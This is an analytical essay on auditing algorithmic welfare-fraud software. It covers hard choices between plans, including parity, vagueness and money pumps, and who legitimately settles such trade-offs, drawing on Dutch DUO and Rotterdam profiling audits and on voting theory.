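The most important objection for audits is that different assessors get different answers, and the choice of scale alone can cause this. Suppose a loss of privacy is moderate and certain, while the gain is serious but only plausible. With scores of 1, 2 and 4, both sides come to 2, and the city may go ahead. With scores of 1, 2 and 3, the loss still comes to 2 but the gain comes to only 1.5, so privacy takes precedence and the city may not go ahead. Alexy has a reason for doubling the scores, but it is hardly strong enough to settle whether officials may read someone's bank statements.

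An auditor can at least find out whether such differences affect the verdict. She could ask two people to score the case separately and give their reasons before they compare answers. If one considers the loss of privacy serious and the other moderate, their results for the original case are 4 and 2, and both reject the search. If a local trial then made the moderate gain certain, the results would be 2 and 1, so the first assessor would still reject the search and the second would leave it to the council. The auditor could then report that the verdict depends on how serious it is to have the city read one's bank statements, and include both assessors' reasons.

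## Choosing when no option is shown to be better

Two assessors can disagree about how serious a loss is, but even one careful person can be unable to decide which option is better. The vendor's plan X scores 90 for detection and 20 for protecting honest applicants, while plan Z scores 20 and 90. If the vendor withdraws plan Y and the council sets its minimum at 15 on both criteria, X and Z are both acceptable. A councillor could study the test results, listen to applicants, and still not be able to say that either plan is better overall.

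A small change to the example suggests that she would be mistaken to conclude that the plans are equally good and that the city could therefore toss a coin.

### A slightly better plan

The vendor improves X so that it scores 91 for detection and still 20 for protection. Improved X finds ten more of the 1,000 faulty applications than plain X and is otherwise identical, so it is better than plain X. If plain X and Z were equally good, anything better than plain X would also be better than Z, and the councillor should choose improved X. But she may still be unable to say that improved X is better than Z, and in that case plain X and Z were not equally good.

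The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the small improvement argument. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, uses the example of someone who has tasted a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream makes the pie tastier than it was, but the person may still not find it tastier than the sorbet. (If the cream makes too little difference to notice, Chang suggests two dollops and some cinnamon.)

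A weighted score can't represent the councillor's judgement. With equal weights, plain X and Z get the same score, so any improvement would break the tie.

### Four explanations

If the plans are neither equally good nor clearly ranked, there are four main explanations of how they might be related:

| Explanation | How X and Z are related | What the council could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better, or they are equal, but the council doesn't know which | Find out more |
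| Vagueness | "Better" is too imprecise to settle the comparison | Adopt a more precise meaning |
| Incomparability | No relation of better, worse, equal or anything similar holds | Pick one without a reason based on their overall merits |
| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | Commit to one |

The ignorance may concern facts, such as how many flagged applicants miss a rent payment, or values, such as how much privacy matters. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) suggests asking whether the choice would still be hard for someone who knew all the relevant facts and values. Chang thinks some choices would be. A person who has tasted two desserts has the final say on which is tastier to her, so if she still finds it hard to choose, she isn't missing any information. The same could be true of someone choosing between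 a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches.

The councillor has no such authority over how bad a six-week wait is for somebody else. Chang replies that a decision requires only practical certainty, which depends on the stakes. You can carry on to work if you are fairly sure you turned off the kitchen lights, but you would need to be much surer that you hadn't left a baby in a hot car. By this standard, a council deciding about other people's rent money should work hard to rule out ignorance before it calls a choice hard for any other reason.

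People often confuse incomparability with incommensurability. Incommensurable options lack a common unit, whereas incomparable options can't be compared at all in the respect that matters. Options can lack a common unit and still be easy to compare. If one plan scores 21 for detection and 5 for protection, and Z scores 20 and 90, Z is obviously better. No unit converts detection into protection, but one point of detection isn't worth 85 points of protection. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, note that some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, use the two words interchangeably. They also point out that a comparison needs a stated respect, since Paris is better than Slough only as something, such as a place for a romantic weekend. An auditor should therefore record whether the council asked which plan better fulfils the charter or which is better for the budget.

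Raz holds that options like X and Z are incomparable. Chang objects that the council could then only choose arbitrarily, whereas people seem to reason about hard choices such as careers or marriage, and sometimes conclude that they have most reason to choose one option. Raz replies that even if a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear can make it rational to choose it. But Chang asks why the want didn't count in the original comparison. If it was relevant, the pear was better all along, and if it wasn't, bringing it in changes the question. Her argument is persuasive for anyone who agrees that reason can settle hard choices, but less so for someone who thinks the council must eventually just pick a plan.

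### Parity or vagueness?

Chang's own explanation is parity. When one plan is better than another, the difference in value favours the better one, and when two plans are equally good, the difference is zero. When two plans are on a par, there is a real difference in value, but it favours neither. Chang thinks people find this puzzling because they expect values to behave like weights, where one object must weigh more than another, less, or the same, whereas values differ in quality as well as quantity. She expects parity when two options are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value overall, like an original but underdeveloped essay and a solid but unoriginal one that both deserve a B. She admits that the boundaries of a neighbourhood are open to dispute.

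If parity exists, the auditor has to be more careful when she eliminates dominated options. Suppose that two versions of the software explain a flag differently, one in a short, clear letter and the other in a long, detailed one, and that the letters are on a par. The first version also delays ten fewer people. Although the first version is no worse in any respect and better in one, Chang shows that it need not be better overall, because ten fewer delays may be too small an improvement to settle a comparison between such different letters. The auditor can safely eliminate an option only when another is better on at least one criterion and better or exactly equal on each of the others.

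The philosopher John Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, thinks vagueness can explain these cases without a fourth relation. He starts with colours. Some colours are definitely redder than a certain reddish orange and others definitely aren't, but for some purplish colours in between, the meaning of "redder" doesn't settle the question. "Better" may be vague in the same way. There would then be several acceptable ways to make "better" precise, and they would rank some options differently.

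To apply this to the city, suppose that any weight for detection from 0.48 to 0.55 is reasonable, with the rest going to protection. Keep Z as it is, keep X's protection score at 20, and vary its detection score:

| Detection score of X | Comparison with Z |
|---|---|
| 77 or less | Z wins under every reasonable weight |
| 78 to 95 | Reasonable weights disagree |
| 96 or more | X wins under every reasonable weight |

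Plain X, with 90, and improved X, with 91, are both in the middle row, so Broome can explain why the improvement didn't help the councillor. On his account, though, she should say only that X isn't definitely better than Z, not that it's definitely not better. *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu, 2011) distinguishes Raz, for whom it is false that either option is better or that they are equal, from Broome, for whom this is indeterminate.

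Broome's main formal argument is based on gradual change. As X's detection score rises from 78 to 95, X comes out ahead of Z under more of the reasonable weights, so the case for X grows steadily stronger. If there were a zone in which X was definitely neither better nor worse than Z, nor equal to it, every version of X in that zone would compare with Z in the same way, and the case for X would seem to stop growing. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive, because something other than vagueness might explain the gradual change.

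He has already had to give up a stronger argument, which relied on what he calls the collapsing principle: if Z is definitely not better than X, but X may be better than Z, then X is definitely better. Luke Elson refuted it with an artificial preference for holidays in large countries, in which size doesn't matter otherwise. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and France may be better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, but it isn't, since it may not count as large. Elson still defends the vagueness view and argues that it doesn't need the principle. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out incommensurability, and offers a formal model that contains both vagueness and several types of incommensurability.

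Chang rejects vagueness for a different reason. If it were merely indeterminate which plan is better, she argues, the council could reasonably settle the matter any way it liked, and the choice would no longer be hard. This conclusion seems hasty. The council could still care a great deal about which meaning of "better" it adopts, because one meaning would favor a plan that leaves far more honest people waiting.

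Neither side has a decisive argument, but the auditor often doesn't need one. Whether X and Z are on a par or the word "better" is too vague to rank them, more testing of the software won't show which is better, and the council shouldn't treat the plans as equally good.

### Two permissible steps to a worse plan

Suppose the city is running improved X. A new council replaces it with Z, which seems permissible because improved X isn't better than Z. Two years later the vendor no longer sells improved X, and the council replaces Z with plain X. This also seems permissible, because Z isn't better than plain X. If each switch costs €50,000, the city has spent €100,000 and ended up with a worse system than it started with, because plain X finds ten fewer faulty applications a year and protects honest applicants no better.

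This can happen because "not worse than" doesn't carry over from one comparison to the next. Z is not worse than improved X, and plain X is not worse than Z, but plain X is worse than improved X. Decision theorists use the term "money pump" for a series of choices that loses someone money this way. An auditor who reviewed each purchase separately would find nothing wrong with either.

The council could prevent the loss with a consistency rule that forbids adopting a plan worse than one the city has given up, unless circumstances have changed. This would rule out the second switch. But if improved X were still for sale, the rule would still let the city return to it, paying twice to end up where it began, so the council should also count the cost of switching.

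A recorded commitment can serve a similar purpose. When the council chose Z, it could have recorded that it was giving priority to sparing honest people. A later council that wanted plain X would then have to explain why that priority no longer held. The record matters more here than the commitment. Chang says that a person can undo a commitment the next moment, and contrasts it with a "resolute choice", a plan that binds later decisions and so avoids money pumps. But a fully binding plan would suit a city badly, because residents may elect a new council to change course. Requiring a reason for the change protects against carelessness and still lets voters change the policy.

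The auditor can use arithmetic to check whether past decisions were consistent. Replacing improved X with Z makes sense only if detection has a weight of at most about 0.496, while replacing Z with plain X requires that weight to be at least 0.5. No single weight justifies both decisions, so the council either changed its priorities or lost track of them, and the minutes should show which.

### Ways to make the choice

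The consistency rule helps with later choices, but the council still has to make the first one. Chang proposes making such choices by commitment. She distinguishes given reasons, which come from the world, from reasons that we create by committing ourselves to something. Suppose that a career in philosophy and one in law are on a par for you. By committing to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, you can give yourself a new reason to choose it. You could also drift into law because it is easier, which Chang considers rational too, but you wouldn't create such a reason by doing so. Similarly, a council could commit itself to not making honest people wait, and would then have most reason to choose Z. It couldn't justify a worse plan in this way, since on Chang's view commitments settle a choice only when the given reasons have left it open.

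Chang's examples mostly involve people who shape their own lives, but a council that committed itself to detection would be shaping the lives of applicants. An applicant could fairly ask why the council's view of what kind of city it wants to run should decide whether she gets her rent money on time. Who may make such a commitment for her is a further question. The council may also be too ready to call two plans on a par when the better one is merely inconvenient.

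A second-stage rule relies less on the council's will. Andersson and Herlitz point out that when some criteria fail to settle a choice, others can help decide it, such as how well an option fits with previous choices. The council might decide to take whichever acceptable plan is easiest to reverse. If the city could cancel Z after a year but had to keep X for five, it would choose Z. Chang's objection to Raz applies here as well. If being able to cancel matters, the council should have counted it from the start, and if it doesn't, the rule is no better than tossing a coin. A defender can answer that predictability is itself valuable. A rule that the council adopts before it sees the plans makes favouritism harder, and one that favours past choices also prevents pointless switching. But favouring past choices would tend to keep whatever system the city happened to buy first.

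A lottery is simpler still. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, notes that random selection is fast, takes few resources and may be fairer. Vendors also can't influence the result by lobbying. But a lottery breaks the link between the decision-maker's thinking and the outcome, which partly releases the decision-maker from accountability. Chang thinks that tossing a coin is never appropriate between options on a par. Wang disagrees about small matters, such as whether to spend a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona. The council's choice isn't small, and the city could give an applicant no reason for picking the plan with weak protection over the other except the result of a coin toss.

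Petersen defends the more modest position that some conflicts have no resolution. An accurate but secretive algorithm may then be morally neither better nor worse than a transparent but less accurate one, and a court could comply with its guidelines by using either. This position is compatible with parity, vagueness or incomparability, and Petersen doesn't need to decide between them. A council that accepts the position can choose Z and reasonably regret what it gave up, without pretending that Z was better.

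Petersen asks how anyone can know that a conflict is irresolvable, and what to do next. It is unclear whether an hour's thought or ten academic papers would be enough to know. Petersen suggests that a society has thought hard enough once everyone affected has had a hearing, and scholars, the public and parliament have discussed all the values. For deciding what to do next, Petersen leans towards democratic deliberation. These answers support each other, but few city purchases would meet the standard they set. A group could also complete the whole process and still disagree about whether one option was better. The process would then have given the council a legitimate way to choose without showing that the conflict was irresolvable.

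The council may instead be unsure which moral theory is right. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), propose weighting each theory by one's credence, or confidence, in it when the theories can be put on a common scale. Suppose the council has 60% credence in a theory on which Z is better than X by 10 units and 40% in one on which X is better than Z by 20. The expected advantage is 0.6 × 10 = 6 for Z and 0.4 × 20 = 8 for X. The council should therefore choose X, although it thinks Z is probably better, because more is at stake if the less likely theory is true.

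The result depends on the units. If X's advantage under the second theory were 14 instead of 20, its expected advantage would be 5.6 and Z would win. Comparing units between theories may be no easier than comparing privacy with detection. A theory that the council barely believes can also determine the decision. If one plan were 1,000 units worse under a theory with a credence of only 1%, that theory would contribute 10 to the calculation, more than either of the others.

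*Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) objects that this approach treats one option as always better than, worse than or equal to another, with the decision-maker merely unsure which. Wang describes a case it would miss, in which experts could be certain about all the relevant values and agree that no single set of weights is correct. They would have no moral uncertainty left and still face a hard choice. Weighting by credence is therefore useful to a council that doubts its principles, but not to one that is confident in them and still can't rank X and Z.

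### Software that never finds a choice hard

Such choices are particularly difficult for software. Goodman explains that developers train a machine-learning model to improve a single number, the output of an objective function. One number can only be larger than, smaller than or equal to another, so the function cannot represent parity. Goodman argues that different conceptions of fairness can be on a par, and that people have to commit to one before anyone can build it into a system. The city's choice between equal precision and equal false positive rates for the harbour and the hill may be an example.

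Wang looks more closely at systems that pursue several objectives at once. Some add up weighted scores, as the planning software in a self-driving car does when it trades safety against comfort and progress. Engineers set these weights by trying out scenarios, and according to Wang nobody claims that the results are a defensible ethical judgement. Adding up scores always produces a winner or a tie. Other systems list the undominated options. Researchers used this method to compare hundreds of simulated policies for allocating donated livers, then left the final choice to policymakers. But such a list doesn't separate hard choices from easy ones, since it can include software that flags nobody, which the council would easily reject.

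Data on past decisions can't supply what is missing. Someone who went to Lisbon may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after some thought, and a record of the trip would look the same in each case. Software trained on caseworkers' old files would have the same problem. A language model can generate text saying that a choice is hard and explaining why, but Wang regards this as imitating a decision-maker, since the model isn't weighing objectives of its own.

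Wang outlines a possible solution but does not test it. Developers could give the software several reasonable sets of weights. If all the sets favoured the same option, the software would choose it, and if they disagreed, it would treat the choice as hard. With weights for detection from 0.48 to 0.55, the software, like the councillor, would rank improved X above plain X but could not rank either against Z. This somewhat weakens Wang's claim that the concept of optimisation is the obstacle, because the software still optimises in the ordinary way under each set of weights. The proposal also fits Broome's account at least as well as Chang's, so software that passed the small improvement test wouldn't show that parity exists.

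Chang is working on her own design. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project to build systems that recognise hard choices and refer them to people. In recruitment, for example, the software would flag two very different candidates who were on a par. The hiring committee would then say which values mattered most, and its answer would shape how the algorithm handled later cases. The project uses simplified models, so it can't yet show how well this would work for a real employer.

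Wang objects that referring hard choices to people sometimes defeats the purpose of automation, since a self-driving car can't wait for its passenger to deliberate. People have also long relied on simpler software that couldn't recognise hard choices either. The first objection is weaker in the city, where an investigation already takes six weeks. The bigger risk is that the software would refer too many applications. If it called 3,000 of the 10,000 hard, caseworkers would probably either fall behind or start approving its suggestions without reading the files.

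Dobbe and colleagues adapt Chang's idea to groups. They argue that a hard choice about a system's design is political when the people who have to live with the system have different interests and unequal power. Such a choice can arise when developers formulate the problem, choose data, decide what to optimise or put the system into service. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to make commitments to the people affected about how the system will operate, give them ways to object, and keep open the option of not building it if objections persist. Such a commitment is closer to a promise than to Chang's kind of commitment, which needs no one else to recognise it. This makes it more useful to an auditor, who can check whether the city told applicants what it would do and then did it. But some people will object to almost any system, and Dobbe and colleagues don't say how much dissent should stop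 one.

An auditor could test the council's judgement by asking each councillor separately to compare plain X with Z and, some weeks later, improved X with Z. A councillor who was undecided at first and then chose improved X probably thought that plain X and Z were nearly tied. One who remained undecided did not think plain X and Z were equally good. The auditor should also ask what further information would change the councillors' minds. A councillor who wants a better estimate of how many people miss their rent lacks information that the city can try to get.

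She could run the software on the same 10,000 applications at every threshold the council considers reasonable, and count the applications that are flagged at some thresholds but not at others. If there are 40, the city can give them to a caseworker. If there are 2,000, whether the payment arrives on time depends, for one applicant in five, on a setting the council could reasonably have chosen differently, and the council should have to explain the threshold it picked.

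## Deciding who settles the conflict

A council that has to explain its threshold may find that nobody chose it. The vendor can ship the software with a default threshold, the city's engineers can leave it unchanged, and the councillors can first learn of it from the auditor.

### The candidates

The council has the clearest claim to decide because voters elected it, it runs the system, and it knows what its budget and investigators can handle. But the savings from better detection go to the city, while the delays fall on applicants, some of whom may not have a vote. A company has a weaker claim because, as Wong points out in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, private organisations answer directly to their shareholders and only indirectly to everyone else. If the auditee decides, the auditor can check that someone with the authority to choose saw the alternatives and wrote down the reasons.

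The auditor understands the measurements better than most councillors and may have seen how other cities handled the same conflict. But nobody elected her, the council probably pays her, and if she chose the threshold this year, she would be auditing her own choice next year. Mökander and colleagues give auditors the smaller job of prompting ethical deliberation at points where it can still change the system and making sure enough documentation exists to answer later questions.

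Auditors find it hard to stay entirely within that role. The Dutch student finance agency DUO used a risk profile to help choose which students to visit at home, to check that they lived away from their parents. After journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had helped in such cases had a migration background, DUO hired the non-profit Algorithm Audit to look for bias. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) expressly gives no normative verdict and leaves the question of discrimination to lawyers. Yet it calls the evidence for one criterion, type of education, insufficient, because the link with misuse was statistically significant in a random sample from 2014 but not in one from 2017. Deciding how consistent the evidence must be before an agency may treat students differently is partly a moral judgment. The government accepted Algorithm Audit's judgment, citing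 the audit and calling type of education an unjustified criterion in a reply to parliamentary questions published by the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2024).

A national legislature has more authority than a council but knows less about any one system. Courts learn a case in detail, but few cases reach them. *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024) describes a deadlock in the Netherlands, where judges assess an algorithm only as part of a wider question of lawfulness, legislators leave the details to technical standards, and the regulator had promised to explain the norms but done little about it. Politicians have mixed incentives, since a minister may gain more from looking tough on fraud than from sparing honest applicants. In *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, the Dutch members of parliament Six Dijkstra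 and Kathmann propose a law that would require qualitative and quantitative tests of the government's risk-profiling algorithms, but someone would still have to decide what counts as passing. Where a law does fix the balance between two values, the auditor only has to check compliance.

The people affected also have a moral claim to take part. Wong cites the all-affected principle, which holds that anyone significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it, directly or indirectly. Applicants know how a six-week wait affects a household, though they have less reason than the council to worry about missed faulty applications.

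*Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (Fontes and Jansen, 2025) draws on 331 survey responses from Amsterdam and workshops there with 30 people, mainly older residents and representatives of youth organisations. The workshop discussions suggested that who decides on a trade-off matters as much as the technical safeguards. Lawful data collection alone did not reassure survey respondents, and most considered income data off-limits, which poses a difficulty for an office that pays income support. A third of participants did not know the EU's data protection law. If a city relies on such a consultation, the auditor should check what people had learned about the system before giving their views.

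An independent panel can combine several of these kinds of knowledge and has no budget to protect, but its authority comes from whoever appoints it. The auditor can examine how the members were appointed and whether the council responded to them.

Dividing the work seems sensible. The legislature can set limits that every city must respect, a panel that includes applicants can examine the options, and the elected council can decide and answer for the result. This arrangement gives the decision to the right people, but the council could still give very bad reasons for it.

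### Reasons that everyone could accept

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, asks which reasons should count. He defines accountability as a relation between two parties. The city is accountable to an applicant if it must justify its conduct to her and may face a sanction if she finds the justification inadequate.

Suppose a city tells an applicant that its software flagged her because her wages are irregular, and she replies that other people's faulty applications are not evidence about hers. If the city's standards always prevail, accountability is only a formality, but if the applicant's always do, one person with unusual standards could have a valid objection to even the most accurate and responsible system.

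Binns's solution is public reason, an idea with roots in Rousseau and Kant that Rawls and Habermas revived. Since reasonable people will keep disagreeing about fundamental values, those who hold power should justify their rules by principles that all reasonable people could accept. Binns borrows the philosopher David Estlund's example that even if the Pope has direct access to God's will, nobody may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

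The council could argue that undetected faults use up money meant for people who qualify, and applicants can accept that as a reason even if they think other reasons outweigh it. The council could not argue that people who ask for help deserve less privacy. The constraint also applies to complaints. If investigators used to leave the hill district alone and the city corrects this, a resident there who objects only to losing that advantage has no public reason for her complaint.

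People may also disagree about evidence. Binns mentions a European court case in which being a woman was correlated with responsible driving but did not cause it. Some people think only causes justify treating individuals differently, and they would apply the same standard to irregular wages. Binns suggests asking whether a causal claim is accepted widely enough to serve as common ground.

Binns defends the demand for public reasons against the objection that it is redundant because democratic laws already constrain the city. He argues that legislators cannot foresee how each system will develop, and that an organisation forced to state its goals and limits may discover that it is about to break the law. He adds that if a model is too opaque to justify, we may decide that the justification fails by default. By that standard, the city has not justified the delay if it can say only that a neural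 network produced the score.

A bigger difficulty is that plans X and Z can both pass. The council could defend either finding more faulty applications or delaying fewer honest people in terms that everyone recognises. Public reason rules out bad arguments but often leaves several good ones that support different choices. Binns calls public reason a partial answer and does not try to settle which principles everyone shares.

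### Four conditions for a fair decision

Norman Daniels and James Sabin faced a similar problem in health care. Even the richest countries cannot fund every treatment that someone can reasonably claim, and no moral principle is detailed enough to determine which claims to refuse. So they ask when a patient who is refused coverage for a treatment they consider appropriate has sufficient reason to accept the refusal as fair and legitimate.

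Their answer, accountability for reasonableness, sets four conditions. Publicity requires the decision-maker to make its decisions and reasons accessible to everyone. Relevance requires decisions to rest on reasons that fair-minded people, who want terms they can justify to one another, would accept as relevant. Under the revision and appeals condition, people must be able to challenge a decision, and new evidence must be able to change it. Enforcement requires public regulation to ensure that the decision-maker meets the other three conditions.

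Wong applies this framework to fairness measures. A health service with a limited budget must refuse some reasonable claims, and so must a city whose districts have different base rates, because it cannot satisfy all the measures at once. Different measures also tend to serve different people. In the COMPAS dispute, judges had reason to care about precision, and defendants about their chance of a wrongful high-risk label. An engineer who picks a measure therefore takes sides in a political dispute, perhaps without noticing.

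Wong also holds publicity to a stricter standard, under which an organisation's use of a measure is illegitimate unless it explains in plain language what the measure will do and to which groups. DUO's history supports this. Its three criteria (type of education, age and distance from the parents' home) had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court rulings. Yet Algorithm Audit found no sign that parliament, the ministry, journalists or lawyers had warned the agency about the risk of bias. The criteria alone did not reveal which groups would receive most of the checks. Pamuk is more sceptical in *Beyond Transparency*, arguing that transparency and individual explanations promise to empower people but create problematic relationships of dependence.

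Relevance is the weakest of the four conditions, because Daniels and Sabin do not define who counts as fair-minded. Wong considers replacing it with a condition proposed by the philosopher Gabriele Badano, which requires decision-makers to look for reasons that every reasonable person can accept. In practice, they should compare how acceptable each option is to the people who object to it most, and choose the option that is most acceptable by that measure.

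In the city's case, Badano's condition arguably favours the retrained software over the version that also reads flagged applicants' bank records. The worst-placed honest applicant waits six weeks under either version, but under the second the city also reads her bank statements. However, the second version delays 400 fewer honest people, which cuts an honest applicant's chance of waiting from 9.4% to 5%. Many applicants might prefer it before they know whether the software will flag them. Badano's condition protects the people with the strongest complaints but gives little weight to how many people have complaints.

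An auditor can turn the four conditions into questions and look for evidence:

| Condition | Question for the city | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Can an applicant find out which fairness measure the council chose, why, and who bears the errors? | A dated public explanation; a test of whether ten applicants understand it |
| Relevance | Did the council answer the objections of the people it expected to lose most? | Attendance lists, minutes, written objections and the replies to them |
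| Revision and appeals | Can a challenge change the policy as well as a single decision? | A log of appeals, their outcomes and any later changes to the software |
| Enforcement | Who outside the council could have stopped the system? | The legal power to do so, and a record of its use |

A council could satisfy all four and still choose badly. The framework leaves this risk because it applies where people don't agree on a standard for judging the outcome and need a procedure they can accept as fair.

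### A commission on welfare profiling

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help select welfare recipients for re-examination, a check that they were still receiving the right benefit. Before its work for DUO, Algorithm Audit convened a commission to consider which personal characteristics a city may use for this selection. It published the commission's advice in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023).

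The five members were a researcher at Rotterdam's regional ombudsman, the ombudsman for the Amsterdam metropolitan area, an alderman from Tilburg whose duties included finance and digitalisation, and two academics, one in law and digital technologies and the other in governance and innovation. They met in Rotterdam on 30 June 2023, and all five approved the text two months later. They judged 17 variables from the Rotterdam case:

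| Verdict | Variables |
|---|---|
| Suitable | Age; missed appointments; reminders to supply information; participation in a programme leading to work; living arrangement, such as living with a partner or housemate; the cost-sharing rule, which lowers benefits for adults who share a home |
| Unsuitable | Postcode or neighbourhood; sex or gender; low literacy; ADHD; visits to a psychologist; number of children; sector of work experience; reason for an appointment; type of contact with the city; assertiveness; professional appearance |

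The commission considered excluding every characteristic that people cannot choose, but found this rule does not work. Nobody chooses their age, yet cities have good reason to exempt people above pension age from re-examination. People can change their postcode in principle but often not in practice. So for each variable, the commission weighed the risk of discrimination against how closely the variable relates to the purpose of the check.

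Missing an appointment without notice suggests that someone is not cooperating. Postcode and low literacy can be proxies for a person's origin. Officials cannot score assertiveness objectively. Data on which occupations lead to welfare claims may be out of date a year later because the job market changes.

The commission's verdict on using low literacy as a variable depended on what the city would do with it. People who struggle to read may well make more mistakes in their applications, and the commission would have been more willing to accept the variable if officials used it to offer them help. But it assumed the variable would lead to a strict check, which people find intrusive and stressful, so it rejected it.

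The commission also rejected xgboost, the method Rotterdam had used, which combines hundreds or thousands of decision trees. The city could tell a resident only that a certain share of the trees had selected her for her age and another share for her living arrangement, which would give her almost nothing to contest. It recommended simpler models alongside expert-written profiles and continuous random samples, which can reveal when a profile keeps singling out the same group.

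The advice is specific enough for an auditor to check a city's list of variables against it, but she would still have to test the results. Even an approved variable such as living arrangement could act as a proxy for origin, because some communities may share homes more often than others.

Algorithm Audit had consulted residents about their experience of re-examination, and thanked Amsterdam's Participation Council for its contribution. But all five people who made the judgement held professional or political posts.

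Meuwese and colleagues hope that advice like this will develop into "algoprudence", something like case law, made up of reasoned but non-binding judgements on particular cases that later panels can build on or dispute. They count the Rotterdam advice among the first examples. They are hardly neutral, since two sat on Algorithm Audit's board and the third on its advisory board. The organisation also presented the advice to the Dutch minister for digitalisation, according to Leiden University's *Algoprudence*. None of this shows that any city has changed its variables because of the advice. The government's reply about type of education relied on the separate DUO audit.

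Others reject the commission's starting point. Delta's *Commission* reports that a Dutch state commission wants the government to stop data-driven profiling and prefers random checks, which it considers less discriminatory and easier to justify. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) recommends banning risk profiling in social security.

DUO found misuse in 3.8% of random checks in 2017, and in 35.3% of cases in 2019 through the process that used the risk profile. At those rates, the agency would need about 26 random checks to find one case of misuse, compared with about three targeted ones. Random checks would therefore mean many more visits to honest students, though the visits would no longer fall mainly on particular groups.

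A city could follow the Rotterdam advice exactly and still fail the state commission's standard. In ordinary case law, a higher court might settle the disagreement, but algoprudence has no hierarchy. An auditor who cites such a panel's verdict should therefore also cite its reasons, which others can test.

### When a panel votes in circles

A panel may agree on which reasons are relevant and still disagree about which value matters most. Suppose that three members rank three of the charter's values like this:

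| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former applicant | Sparing honest people | Privacy | Detection |
| Lawyer | Privacy | Detection | Sparing honest people |
| Treasurer | Detection | Sparing honest people | Privacy |

The former applicant and the treasurer rank sparing honest people above privacy. The former applicant and the lawyer rank privacy above detection, but the lawyer and the treasurer rank detection above sparing honest people. Each member's ranking is consistent, yet the majority's preferences form a cycle.

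A chair who sets the order of the votes can exploit this to choose the result. If the panel first votes between privacy and detection, privacy wins, but sparing honest people then beats it in the final vote. If the panel first votes between privacy and sparing honest people, detection wins the final vote. If it first votes between detection and sparing honest people, privacy does.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Take any rule that has to turn people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking, whatever those people's rankings are. Such a rule cannot meet all three of these conditions:

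- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A and B.
- No single person's ranking always determines the group's.

Weighted scores ran into a related problem earlier, when adding plan W, which nobody wanted, reversed the order of X and Z.

Groups can still make sensible decisions. Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, so a panel could ask how strongly each member feels, but someone would have to decide whether one member's eight out of ten means the same as another's. The panel could also vote on a question whose answers lie along a line, such as how many honest applicants the city may delay. Suppose the members' ideal limits are 400, 600 and 900, and each prefers limits closer to her own. A limit of 600 then beats any other by at least two votes to one. This vote also gives the auditor a limit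 she can check by measurement, whereas a vote for privacy over detection does not set how many accounts the city may read.

Wong objects to relying on votes for a different reason. Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people online which features an algorithm could fairly use and designed the algorithm accordingly. This gave the public influence over the design, but the voters never had to hear from anyone the algorithm might harm or answer that person's arguments. Discussion would let them do both. It could also break a voting cycle by changing someone's ranking, though it might not.

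### Choosing the rules before the cases

Different voting rules can produce different winners, so a council that already knows the members' views can pick the rule that produces the winner it wants. Borowiecki and Law (2026), in *Fairness Trade-offs in Expert Evaluation*, treat the choice of evaluation rules as a constitutional problem. People have to choose the rules before they know the candidates, the evaluators or the circumstances, and should judge the rules by their general properties rather than by whether they produce the desired result in a particular case.

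Borowiecki and Law's main examples are classical music competitions. At the 1980 International Chopin Competition in Warsaw, Ivo Pogorelich's unconventional playing sharply divided the jury and led to his elimination before the final. The pianist Martha Argerich resigned from the jury in protest. They note that the same pattern of scores may look like manipulation or error to one observer and sincere minority judgement to another.

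Suppose five panel members rate the harm of reading bank statements from 1 to 10 and give scores of 3, 3, 4, 4 and 10. The average is 4.8, or 3.7 if the council drops the highest and lowest scores. The 10 may have come from someone with ties to a rival vendor, or from the only member who has ever claimed income support. The council cannot tell which from the score alone. If it decides to drop the highest and lowest scores only after seeing them, it can discard whichever opinion it finds inconvenient.

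A rule that hides information involves a similar trade-off. Panel members who cannot see an applicant's district cannot favour the hill, but they also cannot take high harbour rents into account. Borowiecki and Law conclude that no procedure can eliminate every vulnerability. Their argument is theoretical, so it does not show how often the problems occur on panels like the city's, but it gives the auditor a simple check, comparing the date the council adopted its rules with the date it received the panel's scores. If a rule turns out badly, the council can change it for later decisions, but a change that also saves the council's preferred result deserves more suspicion.

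### Captured panels and empty consultations

An organiser can steer a panel without interfering in its discussion, by choosing the members, the question, the background papers and the order of the votes. Rotterdam did not commission the advice on profiling, which removes one obvious source of pressure, but the Dutch interior ministry was among Algorithm Audit's funders. Algorithm Audit also chose the issues it considered most urgent. The advice includes a caveat that particular statements may not match every member's view, but it does not list the points on which members disagreed.

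Someone has to organise a panel, so a city cannot remove this influence completely. The city can limit it by drawing some members by lot from recent applicants, letting the panel add options (including not using the system), and publishing dissenting opinions. The auditor can ask whether the panel was free to reject every proposed version.

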